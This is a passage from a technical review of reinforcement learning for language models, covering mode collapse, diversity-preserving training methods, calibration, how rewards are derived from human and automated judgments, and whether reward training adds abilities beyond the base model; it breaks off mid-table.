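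A third standard is the model before reward training, since the usual complaint is that this training makes a model less varied. By this standard, the argument about equal rewards explains why training doesn't add variety, but not why it would reduce it. Dymetman shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, as β goes to zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. This filtered model would keep all the variety in the reference model's right answers.

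One of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments also moved the probabilities further than the optimum would. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up writing only one number. Most runs settled on 1, which was the more likely answer before training, but some evidently settled on 2. The formula for the optimum never gives the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the higher probability, so the learning process must have played a part in the runs that settled on 2.

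### What happens along the way

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the updates rather than the optimum. For each answer, they take the product of its probability and its advantage. The log-odds between two answers change at a rate equal to the difference between their products. Two right answers have the same advantage, so the more common one has the larger product, and the log-odds shift further in its favor.

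The question with two right answers shows how much this matters. Without a KL penalty, exact expected updates take the model through these stages:

| Correct overall | First right answer | Second right answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 97.6% | 2.3% | 43 to 1 |

Nothing in the reward favours the first answer. The model favours it because it happened to be twice as common when training began.

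Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, whatever entropy bonus or KL penalty one adds. The table partly supports this. The ratio never stops growing, but it grows more and more slowly, because a right answer has almost no advantage over the average once nearly all answers are right. If the model made no mistakes, the ratio wouldn't move. A KL penalty does more than delay collapse, because it changes what the policy maximises, and at the new optimum the right answers are back at 2 to 1. In a table near the end of their paper, Sinha and colleagues make the milder claim that updates weighted by probability contribute to collapse even when rewards are equal, which seems right.

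The two accounts are compatible, since one describes the result of training and the other describes how the model gets there. Which account matters more in practice depends on the penalty. Training on verifiable rewards often omits the penalty. Every mixture of right answers then earns the same reward, so the mixture the model ends up with depends only on the updates.

Dymetman adds a cause that lies in the model. A network may be unable to represent the penalised optimum, and with a small β, training will then favour whichever reachable policy is correct most often, even if it is repetitive. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, which are correct if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so it has no access to the first symbol when choosing the third. Its easiest way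 to produce a correct sequence is to repeat one symbol. At β = 0.2, 97% of its outputs were 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% were 000. A perfect filter would have given about 49% of the probability to the six correct sequences that do not simply repeat one symbol.

Large language models can look back at the whole text, so this limitation doesn't apply to them. Dymetman cites proofs that models that write one token at a time still can't produce some filtered distributions, but describes the link to mode collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

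### Paying more for rare answers

When the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between equally good answers, changing the rewards can make those answers equally probable. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for what counts as good and find the most probable good answer under the reference model. They then give every other good answer a bonus of β times the log of how many times less probable it is than that answer. In the example with two right answers and β = 0.1, the second answer would earn 1 + 0.1 × log 2, or about 1.07, and the optimum would give both answers the same probability.

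With this change, many runs of the 1-or-2 task produced both numbers about equally often. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts and compared their method with GRPO and RLOO, two standard methods that score each answer against others to the same prompt. The better of their two versions produced an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, 3.9 for RLOO and 4.0 for the untrained model. It also scored highest on a reward model not used in training, but it only matched GRPO on a measure of how much answers differed in meaning, and both scored below the untrained model. In a search for drug-like molecules, the new method found roughly 4–12% more good candidates than the standard method, though in several comparisons the gain was smaller than the spread between runs.

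A KL penalty normally discourages odd text that the reward model overrates, because such text is improbable under the reference model. The bonus for improbable answers cancels that protection for any answer that scores above the threshold.

Sinha and colleagues change the updates instead, by dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it. The factor of probability then drops out of the push, which becomes

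r(i) − p(i) × Σ r(k)

with the sum running over all outcomes. The push is zero when each outcome's probability is its share of the total reward. For two equally good answers that means half each. In the running example it means choosing A 0.4/1.1 = 36% of the time and B 64%, which succeeds in 59% of cases when always choosing B would succeed in 70%. The method is therefore a poor choice when one action is simply better. It also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every reward changes no decision in ordinary one-step training, but under this rule it would bring the two actions to 49% and 51%.

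The reported gains are large when variety is the goal. In one test, researchers gave trained language models puzzles with a known, finite set of valid solutions and measured what share of the solutions each model could find.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| Rebuilding 3D shapes from a top view | 32% | 90% |
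| Finding logical rules that fit the data | 10% | 61% |

Sinha and colleagues' results on molecules are harder to judge. On one task, their method found 1,478 good molecules, while the standard method, REINVENT, found one. But GX-Chen and colleagues ran a method also called REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, and it found 100 good molecules after about 1,400 evaluations. In Sinha and colleagues' test, REINVENT hadn't found 100 after 5,000 evaluations. The set-ups may differ, but such a weak baseline makes the comparison less informative.

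The method also needs outcomes that repeat, because it estimates each outcome's probability from its share of the answers in a group, often 16. If all 16 differ, each has an estimated probability of 1/16 and the correction does nothing. For essays, someone would first have to decide which ones count as the same.

A blog post by Turner and Einhorn, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposes limiting how much a model can learn from one kind of reward. Ordinary training subtracts the average value of the situation from the reward, whereas their method subtracts an estimate of the value of the action taken. Once that estimate is accurate, the reward no longer changes the action's probability. In simple cases, the final logits are the reference model's logits plus the rewards, which is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1. In the running example, B's probability would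 stop at 13%.

Their test on a repeated prisoner's dilemma was inconclusive. The standard method found the best strategy at once, while theirs gave different results in different runs and may have been drifting towards choosing at random. Mode collapse is also harmful only when the abandoned answers were good. A commenter raised this objection with the example of an agent that can save a life or commit a murder, which should always save the life.

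### From expected reward to maximum likelihood

A model's probability p of answering a question correctly also affects which questions it learns from. Ordinary reward training maximises the average of p over all questions, whereas pretraining maximises the average log probability of the recorded tokens. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) considers what would happen if reward training used the logarithm too.

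The two goals are related by the series

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Expected reward includes only the first term. The factor (1 − p)ᵏ in later terms is the chance that k attempts all fail, so estimating more terms takes more attempts. MaxRL includes as many terms as the number of attempts allows. In its simplest form, it adds up the updates from successful attempts and divides by the number of successes, whereas ordinary training divides by the number of attempts. A question with one success in 16 attempts then counts as much as one with 15 successes.

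Each method multiplies the gradient of p by a weight that depends on how hard the question is:

| Chance of success | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 terms | Full log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO weights each question by dividing by the standard deviation of its rewards, which is small for both very hard and very easy questions. It therefore gives a large weight to questions that the model already answers correctly 99% of the time.

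The mechanism behind the ratios of 5, 14 and 43 to 1 still operates under MaxRL. For a single question, MaxRL multiplies the pushes on both right answers by the same weight, so the model passes through the same stages at a different speed. Any gain in variety must come from how training is divided among questions. Changing that division could help because most of the narrowing in the earlier table happened after the model was already right 90% of the time, as the last rows show. Tajwar and colleagues also suspect that GRPO's emphasis on easy questions contributes to its loss of variety, but they leave a detailed analysis for later.

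Their experiments clearly favour MaxRL. A small network trained on a million mazes did better with four attempts per maze under MaxRL than with 128 under RLOO. When SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, was trained on the same school maths problems up to 50 times, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about ten passes. MaxRL was slower at first, but overtook them at around 30 passes and was still improving at the end. On competition maths with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. When a perfect checker picked out the right answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's results. Whether such gains amount to new abilities is a separate question. So far, the method handles only rewards of 1 and 0.

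### When accuracy falls too

In long training runs, a model's outputs sometimes lose variety before its accuracy suddenly drops. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports such drops for two model families, Qwen and Phi, and five training recipes, including versions with a KL penalty.

One explanation for why accuracy collapses during training groups a model's answers into strategies, which are sets of answers that training makes more or less probable together. In a sample of maths solutions, these groups roughly matched methods that a person would recognise, such as two ways of proving the same result. The explanation combines two theorems. The first shows that while accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, training concentrates each question's probability on a single strategy. The second shows that good accuracy over a varied set of questions requires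 a minimum number of usable strategies. This concentration and good accuracy can't coexist for long, so accuracy eventually collapses.

Another theorem shows that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration if the reward gap between strategies is large compared with β, as the table for A and B illustrates at β = 0.01. The first theorem depends on many conditions on the learning rate and the length of answers, and it holds only with high probability, so Huang and colleagues expect some runs to avoid concentration. The repeated drops across recipes are stronger evidence that something goes wrong than the theorems are of what goes wrong.

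They also offer a warning signal, computed from the updates that a group of answers would produce. It equals 1 when the updates are unrelated and rises as they become more aligned. In their runs, it passed an alarm level of 1.013 before accuracy fell. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the signal rose but accuracy did not fall. They attribute this to the small number of possible answers, which violates a condition of their second theorem.

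The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model four hints per question during training, each naming a different method. Another language model writes the hints in advance. A second component balances the methods by slowing the growth of any whose correct solutions are gaining probability faster than the others'. On the 2026 AIME, a school mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best standard recipe. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems. Gains on the other tests for the two Qwen models were between 1.6 and 5 percentage points. The hints alone did little and sometimes lowered scores, so the gains seem to come from the balancing.

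### Calibration

A pretrained model's probabilities can estimate how likely its answers are to be right, as GPT-4's did on multiple-choice questions. Training on reward removes the reason for probabilities to match accuracy, because a model rewarded for being right gets the most reward by always giving the most likely answer. If answer X is right for 70% of a set of questions the model can't distinguish, and answer Y is right for the other 30%, the trained model ends up giving X a probability of 100%, although X is still right only 70% of the time.

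Even with a KL penalty, training on reward can make a calibrated model badly overconfident. If the reference model starts at 70% and 30%, and β is 0.1, perfect training multiplies the odds of X by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, which raises its probability to 99%. This is the correct policy for the training objective, but it is too high as a forecast, which should still be 70%.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. During training, the model's average confidence in its answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They report two calibration errors, averaged over five maths tests. The overall error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by similar confidence. The overconfidence error covers only answers where confidence was too high.

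| | Accuracy | Overall calibration error | Overconfidence error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |

Overconfidence got worse, but the overall error fell because accuracy also rose. Under the paper's formula, the overconfidence error can't exceed the overall error, but it does in both rows, so the researchers presumably averaged it over only the overconfident answers. The model was already poorly calibrated before GRPO. It had also already been instruction-trained, so the experiment doesn't compare a reward-trained model with a base model.

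It is also unclear how much token probabilities can reveal about a model that reasons in writing. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. That product would normally be tiny for a solution of several hundred tokens, so their average of 0.88 suggests that they applied it only to the final answer. By then the model has usually written out its conclusion, and it is nearly certain to copy it down whether or not the reasoning was sound. The overall probability that the model gives a particular answer is the average of that answer's probability over everything the model might have written first.

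Overconfidence could be corrected after training if it were the same everywhere. In the example with X and Y, someone who knew β could turn 99% back into 70%. With a much smaller β, nearly every probability would round to 100%, and the original values would be hard to recover. The GRPO-trained model was between these two cases. Given one right and one wrong answer, it assigned higher token probabilities to the right one about 75% of the time, down from 80% before training. But when the researchers trained a separate network to predict correctness from statistics of the model's tokens, the network was worse than the raw probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the overall error stayed at 0.271.

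Adding a calibration term to the reward works better but can cost accuracy. One such method, RLCR, brought the overall error down to 0.139, but accuracy was 56.5%, about four points below GRPO. Ma and colleagues prove that for an overconfident model, the update that most improves accuracy and the update that most improves calibration point in partly opposite directions, provided that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. (Another of their propositions goes too far. It states that any policy with the highest accuracy must put all its probability on one response, but a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses is just as accurate.)

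Their own method, DCPO, has the model write a confidence figure after its answer, and trains the two parts separately. The reward for the answer depends on whether it is correct. The reward for the figure is higher the closer the figure is to a target, which combines whether this answer was correct with the share of correct answers in the group. Accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with GRPO. The overall error was 0.128, compared with 0.372 when the GRPO-trained model stated its confidence without such training. On a recent set of programming problems the improvement was smaller, with an error of 0.223 after DCPO.

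DCPO does not change the token probabilities of the answer. The group's share of right answers estimates the value of the situation, so the model learns to state a value in words while its token probabilities still serve as a policy. AlphaGo and Allie separate value from policy in much the same way. An average error of 0.128 is still large for anyone who wants to rely on the stated value, and the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model on maths and code, where a program can check every answer.

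## Where do the rewards in language model training come from?

The formulas for reward training treat the reward as given, but in practice developers have to obtain it, often by counting. For preference training, they count how often raters choose one answer over another. For maths and code, they count how often the model's attempts pass a check. Both counts are frequencies, but of judgments and successes rather than of actions people took.

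### From comparisons to a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y with probability

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(X) − r(Y)]))

where r is the reward. Developers fit r with the same cross-entropy loss as behavioural cloning, except that the data are judgments. The loss is lowest when the predicted share of votes equals the recorded share p, which gives

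r(X) − r(Y) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

If 70% of comparisons favour X, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If all comparisons favour X, the gap is infinite, so in practice something has to keep the rewards from growing without limit.

Suppose raters see the result of one case that used A and one that used B. They prefer a success to a failure and toss a coin if the results are the same. B then wins 65% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.62. This gap is on a different scale from the 0.3 difference in success rates, but it ranks the actions correctly, and it doesn't depend on A having been nine times as common. Suppose instead that the developers ask people which action they prefer without showing results, and nine in ten choose A, the usual one. The fitted reward then favours A by ln 9, or 2.2, which is also the gap between the clone's logits.

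### What votes leave out

Votes record which answer each rater prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60% of raters prefer X by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer Y by 5 units, and each votes for their favourite. The fitted reward is higher for X by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, but average utility is higher for Y by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4.

Inconsistent raters reveal a little more. If each person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, those who slightly prefer X would pick it 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer Y would pick Y 99% of the time. X would then win 44% of comparisons, and the fitted reward would favour Y by 0.24. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that many comparisons from one such person would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant. But real datasets pool people without labels, and some people may contribute a single comparison, so one can't sort them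 into groups and fit a reward to each group.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grants. This saves most users a little time, but some low-income students may miss out on college because the chatbot didn't tell them about the aid.

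They prove that even with unlimited comparisons, any fixed procedure for turning them into rewards will sometimes rank answers differently than average utility would. The ranking is correct if the disagreement is random noise of the same kind for every answer, but the effect of a student's family income isn't noise of that kind.

With more than two answers, the fitted rewards rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X.

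| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers X to each of the others, but Y gets the highest reward, about 0.3 more than X. Without Z, X's reward would be 0.41 higher than Y's. Including Z in the comparisons reverses the order of X and Y, even though Z is nobody's first choice. The reward for an answer therefore depends on which other answers the developers collected.

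The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. If nearly all the comparisons were between X and Y, X would stay ahead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real datasets contain only a sparse sample of comparisons and that the network has to generalise from them, which makes it harder to see what rule is being applied.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If X's supporters falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's count would fall to 40% and X would win. Still, Borda count isn't obviously a bad choice here, since 40% of raters rank X last and none rank Y last. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to strong preferences could be dangerous too, because it would favor the people with the most extreme preferences.

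### Attempts to repair the vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wider range where raters seem to disagree. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving. One version of the new model did so on 32% of the prompts when they used its average score, but on 13% when they used the bottom of its range. With the bottom of the range, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Using the bottom of the range makes training more cautious where people disagree, but somebody still has to decide whose view should count.

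Another approach is to change the voting rule. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make the rewards respect majority preferences. X would then come first in the table above. It would also come first in the earlier example where the minority cares five times as much, because the votes don't record how much each person cares and a new rule can't recover that.

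Other methods keep different raters' judgments separate. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists personalised reward models and MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the group that the policy serves worst. These methods are easiest to use when the dataset records who gave each judgment, and few public datasets do. One exception is MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgments from 227 identified raters. *BA-DPO* (2026), which tries to remove biases that raters share, uses this dataset.

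Some judgments may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people who have to rate two greetings, for example, will give a rating because the task requires one. If half the votes on a pair are effectively coin tosses and the other half favour X by 70 to 30, X wins 60% of the votes, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.41 without any change in people's opinions.

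### Familiar text

The frequencies of ordinary text can get into the reward as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour wording that feels familiar, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to find easily read statements more believable. The paper models the reward for an answer y as

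r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and π_ref(y) is its probability under a base model. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers earns more.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A two-standard-deviation increase in an answer's log-probability relative to the other answer's raised its chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

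That is a clear association, but equally correct answers can differ in usefulness. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, and the estimate would include that difference in probability as bias.

The paper goes on to argue that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse. With this reward, the optimum under a KL penalty becomes

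π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Without the bias, if one of two equally good answers starts out twice as probable as the other, the ratio would stay at 2 to 1. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the ratio becomes about 100 to 1. However, the estimate of α comes from log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the measured bias corresponds to an α of only 0.0057 in the formula, and the ratio would rise from 2 to about 2.1. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that the bias exists than that it contributes to collapse.

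Later work also points to other causes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage of training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in preference training. The ordinary chat version lost 38% and then 23%. Most of the loss came before preference training, though the experiment didn't measure human raters' tastes.

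Models now do much of the rating themselves, so their preferences also affect the rewards. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had two families of small models write stories and judge each other's. Later training made the stories 7–25% more predictable per token to a model from the other family. When the models were asked which story was better, their preference for predictable stories grew by less than one percentage point after training, though the data can't rule out growth of about 5 points for the most different pairs. A worse problem was that one trained model, when asked which text was "more creative", preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time.

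A preference for familiar text could also come from the reward model itself, which normally starts out as a language model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. More common words got higher scores in eight of the models. This is partly because cheerful words are common in English, but the effect remained in five models after a correction for that. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, it remained in eight. Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect of word frequency comes from the base model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by the model they started from. Unbiased raters wouldn't remove a preference that comes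 from the base model.

### Counting the model's own successes

With a verifiable reward, a program judges the answers, and the frequencies come from the model's own attempts. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a maths problem and two are correct. The group's average reward, 2/8 = 0.25, estimates the value of the prompt, which is the current model's chance of solving it. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO divides these by the group's standard deviation, which gives about 1.7 and −0.6. *RM-R1* (2025) explains that the group average replaces the separate value network needed by PPO, an earlier method.

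Eight attempts give a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 25%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, and all eight attempts fail about 10% of the time. When they all fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about the problem from the group. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026), which used groups of eight, notes that only the KL penalty can then change the model.

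The estimate of a prompt's value also changes as the model does. If six of eight solutions are correct after more training, the estimate has risen to 0.75, and a correct solution has an advantage of only 0.25. Training now reinforces the same solution less than it did before because the model solves the problem more often.

An update from a single reward can make a worse action more likely. In the running example, the clone's average reward is 0.43, so in a large group of its attempts, a success with A, the worse action, has an advantage of 1 − 0.43 = +0.57 and makes A more likely. Failures with A have an advantage of −0.43 and are more common, so the average over many attempts with A is 0.4 × 0.57 − 0.6 × 0.43 = −0.03, which is A's true advantage.

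In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, every token of a response gets the same advantage, so a mistake that the model later corrects gets as much credit as the correction. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that all correct answers in a group also share one advantage, so a lucky guess gets as much credit as a proof. The useful steps stand out only over many samples, because they appear more often in successful answers than in failed ones.

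### Why train a separate reward model?

Direct preference optimization doesn't use a reward model, and in theory developers should lose nothing by leaving it out. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and no person adds a judgment when it scores new answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that training with or without a reward model produces the same policy if training is perfect and the policies and reward models can express the same set of rewards.

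Their experiments gave a different result. They trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and loss for both routes. In the offline route, the policy learned from the recorded comparisons. In the online route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy learned from the best and the worst. The table, from a later version of the paper, shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policy's summary to one written by a person.

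| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline, then online | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of offline training brought the smaller model to only 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online version barely helped either.

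Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging is often simpler than writing, and that networks need fewer examples to learn simpler things. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction at every junction. For a language model, a reward scores finished text, but logits that act as soft values have to reflect everything that could follow each token. Offline training has to learn all of this from the comparisons, while online training learns the simpler reward from them and then uses computation to work out which tokens lead to high reward.

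This predicts that the advantage should vanish where judging a text is as hard as writing it, and in two tests it vanished or nearly did. With two-word summaries, where hardly anything follows each token, online training added about one percentage point at best. It added nothing when the score was the word overlap with one particular human summary, since a judge would need to know that summary and could then write it out. The two-word test is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o replaced the human raters and such short summaries leave less room for improvement.

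Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles is harder to reconcile with this account, because their model learned to judge routes through its token probabilities without learning to write them. Their explanation is that separate reward models depend less on exact wording. This may account for part of the gap on ordinary summaries, but it doesn't by itself explain why the gap disappeared on two-word summaries.

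### A frequency of what?

A score of 0.7 for an answer could be a share of votes, a success rate or the probability of some words. To tell which, one can check which event's frequency the score measures, what that frequency is conditioned on, and whose behaviour it depends on.

| Number | A frequency of what? | Given what? | Under whose behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for action A | choices of A | the recorded cases | the demonstrators' |
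| 0.7 for action B | successes | that someone took B | nobody's, if the task ends there; otherwise, that of whoever acts next |
| 70% for answer X | votes for X | the prompt and the rival answer | the raters' |
| 2 out of 8 | correct solutions | the prompt and the checking program | the current model's |
| 15% for "one half" | that wording | the text so far | the writers', as a base model estimates it |

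The answers show what would change each number. New raters could change the 70% and more training could change the 2 out of 8, but neither change would affect the other number. Outsiders often can't fill in the row for rewards from human preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers differ strikingly in how they choose raters, instruct them and combine their judgments, and that technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all.

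## Can reward training go beyond what the training data contained?

Training on verifiable rewards can greatly increase the share of problems a model solves. Researchers disagree about whether the model gains new abilities this way or only uses old ones more often. In the running example, reward training makes B the usual choice, but people had already chosen B 100 times. If nobody had ever chosen B, a clone that matched the record exactly would never try it, so no reward could reinforce it.

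### Many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and questions about images, giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

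This can happen with just two problems. Suppose a base model solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. But in 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

A right answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's answers to two competition problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base models and stays within their limits. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model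 however many attempts each was given.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may amount to a single problem.

The measure also needs a limit on attempts. A language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every problem. Saying that a base model "can" solve a problem therefore means that it does so within a practical number of attempts.

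### Raising probabilities to a power

If reward training only makes a model more likely to give the answers it already prefers, the same improvement should be possible without rewards. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised a base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results to sum to one. An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable as that other answer.

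Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately, which can give a different result from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose one answer begins with X and has a probability of 40%, and two answers begin with Y and have probabilities of 30% each. Raising the three probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives the X answer 61%. Doing the same to the first token's probabilities gives X only 16%, because the two Y answers together give Y a probability of 60% before sharpening.

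There are too many possible answers to list, so Karan and Du's program approximates the target. It extends the answer by 192 tokens at a time and tries ten rewrites after each extension. For each rewrite, it picks a random position, regenerates everything after that position, and tends to keep whichever version the base model assigns a higher probability. This generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table compares the program with GRPO training on maths problems. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

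| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in maths and beat it in programming, which the GRPO training hadn't covered. But lowering the temperature alone gave about three quarters of the gain in the first row, so a large part of the improvement came from no longer sampling unlikely tokens. The last row mostly reflects the damage GRPO did to Phi's programming.

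In the running example, the fourth powers of 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.6561 and 0.0001, so A's share rises to 99.98%. The success rate falls to 40%, as it did when the clone's own log-probabilities served as the reward. For the second group of demonstrators, sharpening raises B's share to 99.6% and the success rate from 64% to almost 70%. Sharpening improves the success rate only when the more common answers are also the better ones. A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), explicitly assumes that continuations with higher probability under the base model tend to be correct more often.

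The assumption seems to fail on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reward training raised it to 84.4%. On the 2024 AIME competition, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% after reward training.

They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the reward-trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Over four years of AIME problems, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to raise accuracy to 13.2%. Keeping that opening and using the base model's most probable token at the other positions where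 the two differed gave 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain depended on the trained model's tokens.

This fits the view that reward training changes little, since the base model generated 96% of the tokens. But it also shows that the change isn't sharpening. Reward training can put B ahead of A, which sharpening can't do because raising probabilities to a power preserves the order of the answers. That reversal requires information about results, which the old frequencies don't contain.

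### Rewards unrelated to correctness

More surprisingly, some models improve even when the reward carries no such information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
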